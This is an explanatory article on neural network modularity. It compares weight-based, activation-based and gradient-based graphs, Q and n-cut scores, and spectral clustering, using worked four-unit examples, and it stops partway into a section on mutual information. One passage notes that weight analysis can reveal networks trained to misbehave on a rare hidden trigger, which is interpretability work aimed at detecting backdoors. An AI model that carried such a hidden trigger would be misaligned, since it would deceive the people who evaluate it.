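# Why weight-based, activation-based and gradient-based measures of neural network modularity disagree

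## What a modularity score measures, with a four-unit example

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly inside themselves and only weakly with each other. Engineers design for it so that they can test or replace one part without reworking the others. The inside of an artificial neural network is instead shaped by training, which adjusts all of the network's numbers at once to reduce its errors. The usual training procedure assigns no part of the network to any particular sub-task. Trained networks may still turn out to be modular. Knowing whether they are would be useful because, as Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, anyone inspecting a modular system can study its modules one by one and then combine what they have learned.

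Researchers usually measure a neural network's modularity with tools from network science. They turn the network into a graph (a set of points with lines between them), look for the best way to split the graph into groups, and compute a score for the split. Some researchers base the lines on the network's weights, others on correlations between its units' activity or on gradients. These are all reasonable choices, but their results often conflict. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tried eight ways of drawing the lines and still regarded the definition of modularity as an open problem.

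### Units, weights and gradients

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last layer holds the outputs, such as one number for each category the image might belong to. The hidden layers in between consist of units. Unit i takes the numbers x_j from the layer before it and computes

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j\Big).$$

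The weight w_ij sets how strongly x_j affects the total, and the bias b_i shifts that total. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The result h_i is the unit's activation. In convolutional networks for images, researchers usually treat a whole channel (one small filter and its responses across the image) as a single unit.

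Weights and biases are fixed after training, so a researcher can read them from a stored file without running the network. Activations change with the input, so any statistic computed from them depends on the dataset as well as the network.

A partial derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. The gradient of a quantity is the list of its partial derivatives, so it describes how sensitive the quantity is to each variable. Training uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, to repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradients of several quantities form a table called the Jacobian, with one row for each quantity and one column for each variable. Two Jacobians matter for a hidden layer. The Jacobian of the hidden activations with respect to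 the inputs shows how each input affects each unit, and the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the hidden activations shows how each unit affects each output. The entries can differ from one input to the next because ReLU has slope one for positive totals and slope zero for negative ones, so Lange and colleagues averaged over a dataset.

### The four-unit network

A very small network is enough to produce the central difficulty. It has two inputs, four ReLU units and two outputs:

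$$h_1 = h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_3 = h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

$$y_1 = h_1 + h_3, \qquad y_2 = h_2 + h_4.$$

Every connection in these equations has weight 1, and all biases are zero. The two inputs are independent, and each is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so there are four equally likely cases.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
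| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The columns for h1 and h2 are identical, and so are the columns for h3 and h4. In the Jacobian with respect to the inputs, h1 and h2 both have the row (1, 0) because they respond to x1 but not x2. Units h3 and h4 both have the row (0, 1). Grouping the units by their inputs therefore gives {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}.

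The units can also be sorted by the outputs they affect. Setting h1 or h3 to zero lowers y1 and leaves y2 unchanged, while h2 and h4 affect only y2. In the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the hidden activations, h1 and h3 share the column (1, 0), and h2 and h4 share the column (0, 1). Sorting by outputs therefore gives {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}, which splits both pairs formed by sorting by inputs.

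| | feeds y1 | feeds y2 |
|---|---|---|
| driven by x1 | h1 | h2 |
| driven by x2 | h3 | h4 |

In this second table, the rows group the units by input and the columns group them by output. Lange and colleagues call a similarity measure upstream if it treats two units as similar when inputs drive them in similar ways, and downstream if it treats them as similar when they affect the output or the loss in similar ways. In the four-unit network, an upstream measure recovers the rows and a downstream measure recovers the columns. Each grouping is correct for the kind of similarity it describes, so more data would not resolve the disagreement.

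The example is contrived. Its two outputs always have the same value, so we can distinguish the columns only by looking at the wiring or intervening on a unit. One unit could also replace h1 and h2 if it fed both outputs. Redundancy of this kind does occur in practice. Lange and colleagues found that dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, pushes sets of units towards being near-copies of each other. The example also leaves out the complication of changing Jacobians, because all of its inputs are positive and every ReLU therefore has slope one.

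### From a network to a score

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a weighted graph, each edge has a number for the strength of the link. A partition assigns every node to exactly one group. To compute a modularity score for a trained network, a researcher needs two rules. The first specifies what counts as an edge between two units and how strong it is. The second takes the resulting graph and a partition of it, and returns a number that rates the partition.

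How a network divides into modules depends on how its edges are defined. If edges join units with the same input, the four-unit network has an edge between h1 and h2 but none between h1 and h3. If edges join units with the same output, it has an edge between h1 and h3 but none between h1 and h2. The two graphs have the same four nodes, but any sensible rule for judging splits will divide them differently.

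Published studies define the graph's edges differently. Filan and colleagues gave each edge the absolute value of the weight between two neurons. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, drew some graphs that way and others from correlations between activations. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) applies one scoring formula twice to the same recurrent layer (a layer whose units feed back into each other). It calls the score from the weights structural modularity and the score from the correlations between units' activity functional modularity. Lange and colleagues consider the relationship between the two unclear, and cite evidence that even extremely sparse connections between modules do not always keep the modules' functions separate. The choice of nodes can also affect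 the result. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes networks that look non-modular unit by unit but show clear modularity in combinations of units.

For judging a split, two formulas dominate. One is the Q score, which *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, gives in its standard form:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

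Here A_ij is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, k_i is the total edge weight at node i, and m is the total edge weight of the graph. The factor δ is 1 when i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count. The term k_i k_j / 2m is the expected edge weight between i and j if edge weight were distributed at random while each node's total stayed the same. Q is the share of edge weight that falls within groups, minus the share expected there by chance. A higher Q means more modular, and putting all nodes into one group gives a Q of exactly zero.

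Two triangles joined by a single edge form a graph with seven edges, each of weight 1 in this example. If each triangle is a group, six of the seven edges lie inside a group. Each triangle has half of the graph's total edge weight, so we would expect a quarter of the weight to fall inside each by chance, or half in total. Therefore Q = 6/7 − 1/2 = 5/14, or about 0.36.

The other formula is the normalised cut, or n-cut. Write W(X, X̄) for the edge weight that leaves a group X, and vol(X), the group's volume, for the sum of k_i over its nodes. For a partition into groups X_1 to X_k, Filan and colleagues define

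$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\ldots,X_k) = \sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_g,\bar{X}_g)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_g)}.$$

A lower n-cut means a more modular network. Each triangle has volume 7, and one unit of edge weight connects it to the other, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7. Filan and colleagues also interpret the formula in terms of probability. If you pick a group at random, then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, k. For the triangles, this is 1/7.

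Hod and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the sum and credit this version to Ulrike von Luxburg, while *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) omits the half in its two-group version. The factor doesn't change which partition is best, but the same partition of the same graph has an n-cut of 1/7 with it and 2/7 without it, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing values across papers.

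The n-cut divides by volume because minimising only the edge weight between groups often just separates a single node from the rest, as Von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) explains. Suppose a seventh node is attached to one of the triangles by an edge of weight 1/2. The cut with the least weight removes that node and leaves the triangles together. But all of the lone node's edge weight leaves its group, so its term in the n-cut is 1, and the whole split has an n-cut of about 1.03. Separating the triangles gives about 0.27, so the n-cut favours that split.

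Q values can be compared across partitions with different numbers of groups, but n-cut values cannot. Lange and colleagues let their search determine the number of groups when using Q, and it rarely used more than six for a layer of 64 units. With n-cut, the number has to be fixed beforehand, because a single group containing everything has an n-cut of zero, the best possible value. Filan and colleagues report average n-cuts of 2.00, 4.56 and 7.14 for similarly trained image classifiers divided into 4, 7 and 10 groups, respectively.

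For partitions into a fixed number k of groups with equal volumes, n-cut = k − 1 − kQ, so the two formulas rank partitions identically. They can disagree when volumes are very unequal. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and they retrained those networks. Splitting one such group from the rest of the network makes both n-cut and Q close to zero, so the network looks almost perfectly modular by n-cut but not modular by Q.

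A high Q does not guarantee that a network is modular in an engineer's sense either. The formula's chance baseline comes from the study of randomly connected graphs. Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that this baseline applies to groups of units with similar functions, and they treat Q as a proxy.

### Why selection theorems need a measure

Measuring modularity properly became somewhat urgent in the search for selection theorems, which are results about the internal structures that an optimisation process, such as natural selection or neural network training, will tend to favour across a broad class of environments. The posts collected as *Selection Theorems* describe a project on modularity that began in 2022 at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme for people new to AI safety, under the mentorship of the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The project aimed to work out how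 to measure modularity and which factors select for it in learned systems. These aims are connected because a theorem that training favours modular networks has to define "modular", and if the definition rests on an arbitrary choice of edges or of the number of groups, so does the theorem. It would be worse still if rewriting the weights could change the score without changing the network's output for any input, since the theorem would then be partly about notation.

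Experimental claims about what favours modularity also depend on how the graph's edges are defined. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) finds that noise which grows with a unit's activation drives deep nonlinear networks towards modular wiring on a task made of four independent functions. The analysis first rescales each unit's incoming weights to a common length and takes their absolute values. This is a sensible way to define the edges, but the finding is therefore about wiring, and a graph of activations or gradients could in principle look different.

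### Disagreeing on the score and disagreeing on the groups

Two researchers who define the same network's edges differently can disagree about how modular it is, which units belong together, or both.

Two measures can find the same groups but give different scores. In the triangle network, a rule that exaggerates strong links might double the weight of the edges inside each triangle and leave the connecting edge unchanged. The best groups would still be the two triangles, but Q would rise from 0.36 to 0.42. Measures can also give the same score but find different groups. The wiring of the four-unit network looks the same if inputs swap places with outputs and h2 swaps places with h3, so a measure of shared inputs and a matching measure of shared outputs must give it equal scores. They still group its units differently, which a comparison of scores alone would miss.

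Lange and colleagues find differences in Q between measures hard to interpret, and think these differences would mostly stop mattering if the measures agreed on the groups. That seems right, at least for anyone who wants to take a network apart and study the pieces, because the groups, not the score, determine what the pieces are. But in the networks that Lange and colleagues trained, upstream and downstream measures found different groups.

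Two measures can give different groups even when their graphs are similar, because a graph can have several equally good partitions. A ring of six nodes with equal edges splits into two arcs of three in three different ways, each with Q = 1/6, and a search algorithm may return any of them. Lange and colleagues therefore added a transfer test. They took the best groups under measure A, computed their Q on the graph from measure B, did the same in the other direction, and averaged the two values. If the transferred groups have nearly as high a Q as each graph's own best groups, the two measures have found different good partitions of similar graphs. In the four-unit network the transfer fails completely, because no edge lies inside a group when {h1, h3} and {h2, h4} are applied to the graph that joins units with the same input.

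## Computing a score from the weights

A network's weights already connect its units, so they are the most direct source of edges. In the standard example, Filan and colleagues turn the weights into a graph and then search for a partition with a low n-cut.

### From stored weights to a graph

In a fully connected network, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, each input pixel, hidden unit and output becomes a node. Edges join nodes in adjacent layers and carry the absolute values of the weights, so weights of 0.8 and −0.8 give the same edge. Filan and colleagues drop any unit whose weights are all zero. Such units are common after pruning, which sets most of a trained network's weights to zero.

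In a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. One channel takes input from another through a small grid of weights, often three by three, called a kernel slice. Filan and colleagues set the weight of the edge between the two channels to the sum of the absolute values in the grid (the L1 norm). A slice with four entries of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere gives an edge of weight 2. They also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares, which would be 1 here) and got similar results.

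Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation between layers. It subtracts a channel's average response, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift. After training these numbers are constants, so the step is equivalent to multiplying the channel's incoming weights by γ divided by the standard deviation, then adding a constant. Filan and colleagues apply this multiplier before they compute the edges. Otherwise a channel with very large weights would look strongly connected even if batch normalisation shrank its responses back to an ordinary size.

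### From the graph to groups

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering, which gives each node a position in space and groups nodes that lie close together.

The positions come from a matrix called the normalised Laplacian. If A is the table of edge weights and D is the diagonal table of each node's total edge weight d_i, then

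$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A), \qquad (L_{\text{norm}}\,u)_i = u_i - \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j A_{ij}\,u_j.$$

The second equation shows that the matrix takes a list u, with one number for each node, and replaces each number with the difference between it and the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that the matrix multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, every node's number is close to its neighbours' weighted average, so the numbers change little across strong edges and mostly across weak ones.

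The smallest eigenvalue of any graph is 0, and its eigenvector has the same number at every node, so it doesn't help split a connected graph. For the two triangles from the previous section, the next eigenvalue is about 0.20. Its eigenvector is 1, 1 and 0.59 on one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 on the other, with 0.59 and −0.59 at the ends of the connecting edge. Splitting the nodes by sign recovers the triangles.

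For k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each node's k entries as its coordinates. It then runs k-means, which places k centres, then repeatedly assigns every node to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its nodes. The n-cut of the resulting groups is the network's score. Because the search is approximate, the score can be higher than the lowest n-cut the graph allows. The result also depends on where the centres start. Filan and colleagues normally used ten random starts, but raised this to 100 for large image classifiers because the clustering was less stable.

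They fixed k at 12 for their main results. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* instead chooses the number of groups by finding the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. In the networks it found to be modular, this gap comes after the fourth eigenvalue, which matches the four functions in the task.

### What trained networks scored

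An n-cut is hard to interpret without a baseline. Filan and colleagues made one by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer, clustering the shuffled network in the same way, and repeating this many times. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights, including the zeros, but changes their positions. The comparison therefore tests whether the learned arrangement of weights is unusually clusterable. Because shuffling also changes the function the network computes, the comparison doesn't test whether the score would stay the same if the weights changed but the function did not.

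The table gives some of the results from 2021.

| Network | k | n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned digit classifier | 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 |
| Pruned digit classifier, trained with dropout | 10 | 6.688 | 7.421 |
| VGG-16 | 12 | 7.800 | 8.213 |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 4.125 | 4.185 |
| Inception-V3 | 12 | 2.906 | 2.938 |

The digit classifiers had four hidden layers of 256 units and were trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Pruning removed 90% of their weights. Their two rows each average ten networks, and each of the twenty networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its own shuffles. The other rows each show a single network that other researchers had trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each of these networks had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles.

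These differences are statistically significant but not large. For the digit classifiers trained without dropout, the chance that an edge followed from a neuron in one group leads to another group (the n-cut divided by k, the number of groups) is 71%, compared with 74% after shuffling, so most of a typical group's edge weight still goes to other groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same study, calls its trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The result also depends on k. With k = 2, the same digit classifiers scored 0.333, compared with 0.330 for their shuffled versions, and none was significantly more clusterable than chance.

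To test whether the extra clusterability comes from learning or is a by-product of the training procedure, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of pure noise with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles, scoring 9.336 against 9.326 (lower is more clusterable). When there were few enough to memorise, networks trained without dropout scored 8.746 against 9.154, and each of the ten scored lower than all of its shuffles. This is fairly good evidence that clusterability develops along with learning.

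They also tested whether a task could encourage modularity. Each image contained two digits side by side. In one version the digits always matched and the network had to name them, while in the other they were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The sum task should favour processing the two halves separately, and after pruning, the networks trained on it had a lower n-cut (8.460, against 8.923 for matching digits). With pictures of clothing instead of digits, the sum task gave the higher n-cut (8.637, against 8.447), although the gap between trained and shuffled networks was still slightly wider for that task. So the score seems to respond to the structure of the task, but not very reliably.

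Shuffling can also give an odd baseline. Pruned digit classifiers trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, had a mean n-cut of 10.063, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. By this measure the trained networks were far less modular than chance, probably because a few large weights dominate each layer, and scattering them at random creates small, nearly isolated groups, which lower the n-cut.

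Raw scores from different architectures are even harder to compare. Inception-V3 has a much lower n-cut than VGG-16, but so do versions of it with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues attribute the low score to Inception-V3's modular design, and engineers built much of that structure in before training.

### The four-unit network is a ring

The weight graph of the four-unit network has eight nodes (two inputs, four hidden units and two outputs). Its eight edges, each of weight 1, form a ring that runs from x1 through h1, y1, h3, x2, h4, y2 and h2, then back to x1.

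To split a ring into two connected halves, we cut two edges. Each half then contains four nodes with two edge ends each, so its volume is 8, and

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{2}{8} + \frac{2}{8} = 0.5, \qquad Q = \frac{6}{8} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.25.$$

There are four ways to do this, and they all score the same.

| One half | Other half | Hidden units grouped by |
|---|---|---|
| x1, h1, h2, y1 | x2, h3, h4, y2 | input |
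| x1, h1, h2, y2 | x2, h3, h4, y1 | input |
| x1, h1, h3, y1 | x2, h2, h4, y2 | output |
| x2, h1, h3, y1 | x1, h2, h4, y2 | output |

The input grouping and the output grouping tie for the lowest n-cut of any two-way split, so the score doesn't favor either. Spectral clustering will still return one of them. The ring's second-smallest eigenvalue, about 0.29, belongs to two independent eigenvectors, and any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector, so the groups depend on which mixture the software computes. Choosing the number of groups by maximizing Q doesn't help either. The highest Q is 0.28, and eight three-group splits tie for it. Four of them keep together a pair of units with the same input, and the other four keep together a pair with the same output.

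A different rule for edges breaks the tie using the same weights. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* links two units in the same layer by the cosine similarity of the absolute values of their incoming weights. The similarity is 1 when these values are proportional and 0 when the units have no source in common. Here h1 and h2 have similarity 1, h1 and h3 have similarity 0, and the layer splits into {h1, h2} and {h3, h4} with an n-cut of zero. Applying the rule to outgoing weights instead gives {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}, also with an n-cut of zero, so researchers who agree to use only the weights can still get opposite answers.

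Exact ties are unlikely in large trained networks, but near-ties can have a similar effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a graph of 144 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) in the language model GPT-2. It clustered the connected part ten times with different random seeds. Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, but the groups changed. Agreement with the first run averaged 0.84 and fell as low as 0.67 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement.

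### A score that can guide training

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a score simple enough to use as a training target. Theirs applies to the weights between two adjacent layers. If W_ij is the weight between unit i in one layer and unit j in the next, and g gives each unit's group, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{1}[g(i)=g(j)]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

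The indicator is 1 when both units are in the same group and 0 otherwise, so C is the share of squared weight that lies inside groups. C is 1 when no weight crosses between groups. Once the groups are fixed, C is differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can raise C while lowering the usual loss.

With k groups of equal size and no relation between the weights and the groups, we expect C to be 1/k. In the language model Pythia-70m, before any training for modularity, C was 0.24 for four groups, close to the expected 0.25. The 1/k baseline doesn't hold for unequal groups. If one of two groups contains 90% of the units in both layers, the expected value is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so a C of 0.8 would be no higher than chance. Golechha and colleagues avoided this problem by using groups of equal size when they trained for modularity.

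Squaring the weights makes large weights, including those between groups, count more heavily. This can change how modular a network appears. If a unit has one weight of 3 inside its group and three weights of 1 leading out, half of its absolute weight is inside the group, but three quarters of its squared weight is.

In the four-unit network, C depends on which layer of weights we score. We put each input or output node in the group that gives the higher C.

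| Hidden groups | C, inputs to hidden | C, hidden to outputs | C, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| {h1, h3}, {h2, h4} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each layer of weights, scored alone, gives one grouping a perfect score and the other a score no better than chance. Pooling the two layers gives the two groupings equal scores again.

### Data, signs and biases

A weight graph is the same whatever data the network processes. If x2 were always zero, h3 and h4 would never activate, but the four-unit network's graph would still be a ring of eight equal edges. The weight on an edge may therefore be a poor guide to how much signal passes along it when the network is used.

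Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the weights. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* justifies this by arguing that what matters is whether one unit receives input from another, regardless of the input's sign. That is reasonable for a study of wiring, but positive and negative weights can cancel. Suppose we add a third output, y3 = h1 − h2, to the four-unit network. Since h1 and h2 are always equal, y3 is always zero, yet the graph gains two full-strength edges.

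*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the signs of the weights by computing two versions of Q, each with its own chance baseline. One uses only the positive weights, and the other uses only the sizes of the negative weights. The score is the first minus the second. A strong negative weight between two units then counts against putting them in the same group, whereas in the absolute-value graph it counts in favour. The better choice depends on whether units that suppress each other should count as belonging together. For a circuit that works by mutual suppression, the signed version could separate the units a researcher wants to study as one module.

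The most awkward omission is the biases. Some ReLU units have a negative total on every example and so never activate, as *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) explains, and a sufficiently negative bias is enough to cause this. Consider a fifth hidden unit,

$$h_5 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 10),$$

that feeds both outputs with weight 1. The inputs are never larger than 2, so the total is at most −6 and h5 is always zero. The network gives the same outputs as before in all four cases. Its weight graph, however, has four new edges, and the best two-way n-cut rises from 0.5 to about 0.61. If we raise all four of h5's weights to 5 and lower its bias to −50, the unit is still silent but the best n-cut becomes 0.79. A unit that does nothing has made the network look considerably less modular.

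Filan and colleagues' rule of dropping units with no remaining weights wouldn't catch h5, because its weights are not zero. Training may not remove such a unit either. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) defines an inactive neuron as one that outputs zero on the whole training set, and notes that its incoming weights then receive little or no gradient, which makes recovery difficult. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter language model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

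A researcher could run the network on some data and delete the silent units before building the graph, but the score would then depend on the data. Deleting them is also risky because a unit that is silent on one dataset may activate on another. *Neurons in Large Language Models* leaves open whether its silent neurons can never activate or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the text. Unit h5 responds to such a rare pattern. When both inputs are 6, it outputs 2 and raises each of the network's outputs from 12 to 14.

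### The case for using weights

That example also gives a reason to measure weights. Someone who tested the four-unit network only on inputs of 1 and 2 would see no sign in its activations that h5 could do anything, but the weight graph would include it. *Weight Oracles* (2026) makes the general point that activation-based methods cannot detect hidden behaviour unless the researcher knows which inputs to try. This matters most when someone may have trained a network to misbehave on a rare trigger.

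A score can also be computed from the weights when the training data is private or lost. It doesn't depend on a choice of inputs, so two researchers who follow the same procedure will build the same graph. Their scores can still differ if they use a different number of groups or a different random seed. Rescaling units can also lower the score without making the network more modular, so Filan and colleagues had to normalise the weights when training for low n-cut.

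Neighbouring work offers some evidence that weights hold useful information about what a network does. *Weight Oracles* cites a 2020 study by Unterthiner and colleagues in which simple statistics of the weights predicted networks' performance, accounting for at least 98% of the variation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) generated explanations of a language model's internal features from its weights, and at most of the layers tested these explanations scored higher for clarity than ones generated from activations. Neither result is about modularity, but both make it less likely that a graph built from weights alone misses everything important. Such a graph can still count things that make no difference on the inputs a network actually receives, as h5 shows.

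## Computing a score from activations

To base the score only on what a network does on its data, a researcher can run the network on many inputs, record the units' activations, and draw edges between units whose activations rise and fall together. The edges in this similarity graph measure how similarly two units activate, whether or not a weight connects them, so h1 and h2 get a strong edge even though neither feeds into the other.

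Building this graph takes more decisions than building a weight graph, and each of them can change the score.

### What to record

Hod and colleagues run the network on a validation set of examples held back from training. Two units may still have similar activations only because of which examples were sampled. *FlowGenesis* (2026) checks for this by grouping neurons on one subset of examples and recomputing their correlations on another. This check can detect similarities that arise by chance in one subset, but not those caused by a bias that both subsets share.

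A language model's graph can change with every text. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) builds a separate graph for each text by correlating the neurons' activations over that text. Some structure seems to persist, since *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found groups of co-active neurons that stay largely the same across varied inputs.

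Researchers also have to choose whether to use a neuron's value before or after the ReLU. Hod and colleagues use the value before it, because they expect the size of a negative value, which the ReLU would set to zero, to carry information about whether the feature the neuron detects is present.

Silent units such as h5 affect the score if the activation graph uses values from before the ReLU, but not if it uses values from after it. Before the ReLU, h5's totals in the four cases are −8, −7, −7 and −6. They rise with both inputs, and h5's squared correlation with each of the other hidden units is 0.5. With squared correlations as edge weights, including h5 lowers the best Q for the hidden layer from 0.5 to 0.22. After the ReLU, h5 is always zero, so it has no edges and Q stays at 0.5.

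A convolutional channel produces a grid of responses to each image, which the researcher has to reduce to one number before computing correlations. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) allows any reduction function, while Hod and colleagues sum the absolute responses. The sum discards position, so two channels that respond in opposite corners of the same images can have identical sums.

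### How to compare two units

Lange and colleagues start from the covariance. If h_i(x_k) is unit i's response to input k, h̄_i is its average response and K is the number of inputs, the edge between units i and j is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|.$$

They also use a normalised version,

$$\hat S_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{S_{ii}\,S_{jj}}},$$

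which is the absolute value of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and runs from 0 to 1. A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero when a unit never varies.

The argument for plain covariance is that the directions of greatest variance in the activations affect learning and correspond to differences that people notice. However, a few highly variable units can dominate the score for the whole layer. Suppose that x2 in the four-unit network takes the values 1 and 11 instead of 1 and 2. The covariance between h3 and h4 becomes 100 times that between h1 and h2. Nearly all of the edge weight is then between h3 and h4, and the input grouping has a Q of 0.02. With correlations, its Q is still 0.5.

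Hod and colleagues use the squared Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank before computing the correlation, because they see no reason to expect relationships between neurons in a nonlinear network to be linear. If one unit outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four inputs and another outputs 1, 2, 3 and 100, the Pearson correlation is 0.79 but the Spearman correlation is 1. Neither correlation works well when the relationship changes direction, as when one unit responds to both very high and very low values of another.

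If edges are weighted by the squared or absolute correlation, two units whose activations always move in opposite directions get the strongest possible edge. *FlowGenesis* keeps the sign and defines the distance between two neurons as one minus their correlation, which places such a pair as far apart as possible. The same two units could therefore be assigned to the same module in one study and to separate modules in another.

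### One layer or the whole network

Lange and colleagues score each hidden layer separately. To find the partition with the highest Q, they first split the units according to the signs of an eigenvector, as in the triangle example, and keep splitting as long as Q rises. Then they repeatedly pick a random unit and reconsider its group, sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q so the search can escape a poor solution. Their baseline is 100 untrained networks of each architecture rather than shuffled weights.

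Hod and colleagues try both a single graph of the whole network and separate graphs for each layer and its neighbours. When a group in the whole-network graph spans several layers, they analyse its members one layer at a time, because different layers tend to represent different things.

Adding nodes to the graph can by itself change the score. In the hidden layer of the four-unit network, with independent inputs, grouping the units by input gives a Q of 0.5. If we add the inputs and outputs to the graph and join every pair of nodes by their squared correlation, the highest Q is 0.22. The best grouping still divides the hidden units by input. Because y1 and y2 are always equal and correlate equally well with both halves, the search puts both outputs in the same half, and either half gives the same Q.

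### The same weights with correlated inputs

So far the two inputs have been independent. Now let them have correlation r, with each still equally likely to be 1 or 2. At r = 0.5, for instance, they match in three quarters of the examples. Units driven by the same input have correlation 1 and units driven by different inputs have correlation r. The hidden layer's graph has two edges of weight 1 and four of weight r, so for the input grouping

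$$Q = \frac{2}{2+4r} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{1+2r} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Squared correlations replace r with r² in this formula.

| Correlation r between the inputs | Q, absolute correlation | Q, squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Every row describes the same network with the same weights. Putting all the units in a single group gives Q = 0, so once the input grouping scores below zero, a search for the highest Q finds no modules. At r = 0.6, a researcher would report no modules using absolute correlations and two using squared correlations.

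Two computations can exchange no information and still look connected because their inputs are correlated. Participants in the AI Safety Camp project on selection theorems gave the example in 2022 of a network that counts both the ducks and the shadows in a picture. It might do this with two completely separate sets of units. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the data, both counts tend to rise together, and so do the activations behind them. An activation graph then has strong edges between the two separate modules.

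Something similar may happen in trained networks. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of numbers, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the answer to each rule, then scored how far the weights specialised in single rules. In the deepest hidden block, the median score rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 with a strong one. The correlations between units' pre-ReLU totals shifted most clearly towards zero in the first hidden layer under a mild penalty, while stronger penalties moved more of the deeper layers' correlations to intermediate values. Correlations may have persisted because all five rules use the same two numbers, so units that serve different rules still vary together.

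Researchers who know which features drive the data can correct for the correlation. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) measures how much a neuron's activity reveals about each source (an underlying feature of the data) given the values of all the other sources. For example, among pictures with the same number of shadows, the activity of a duck-counting unit still varies with the number of ducks. This works for generated data with known sources, but nobody has a list of the sources for ordinary photographs.

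The study also found that when the training data left out certain combinations of source values, the networks learned neurons that mixed the sources. Correlated training data can therefore join two computations in the network itself, so not every effect of correlated data is an artefact. In the table above, however, only the inputs used for measurement change, so the fall in Q can't reflect any change in the network.

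### Why mutual information does not solve the problem

The AI Safety Camp team wanted to measure the information that parts of a network send to each other. The obvious candidate is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}.$$

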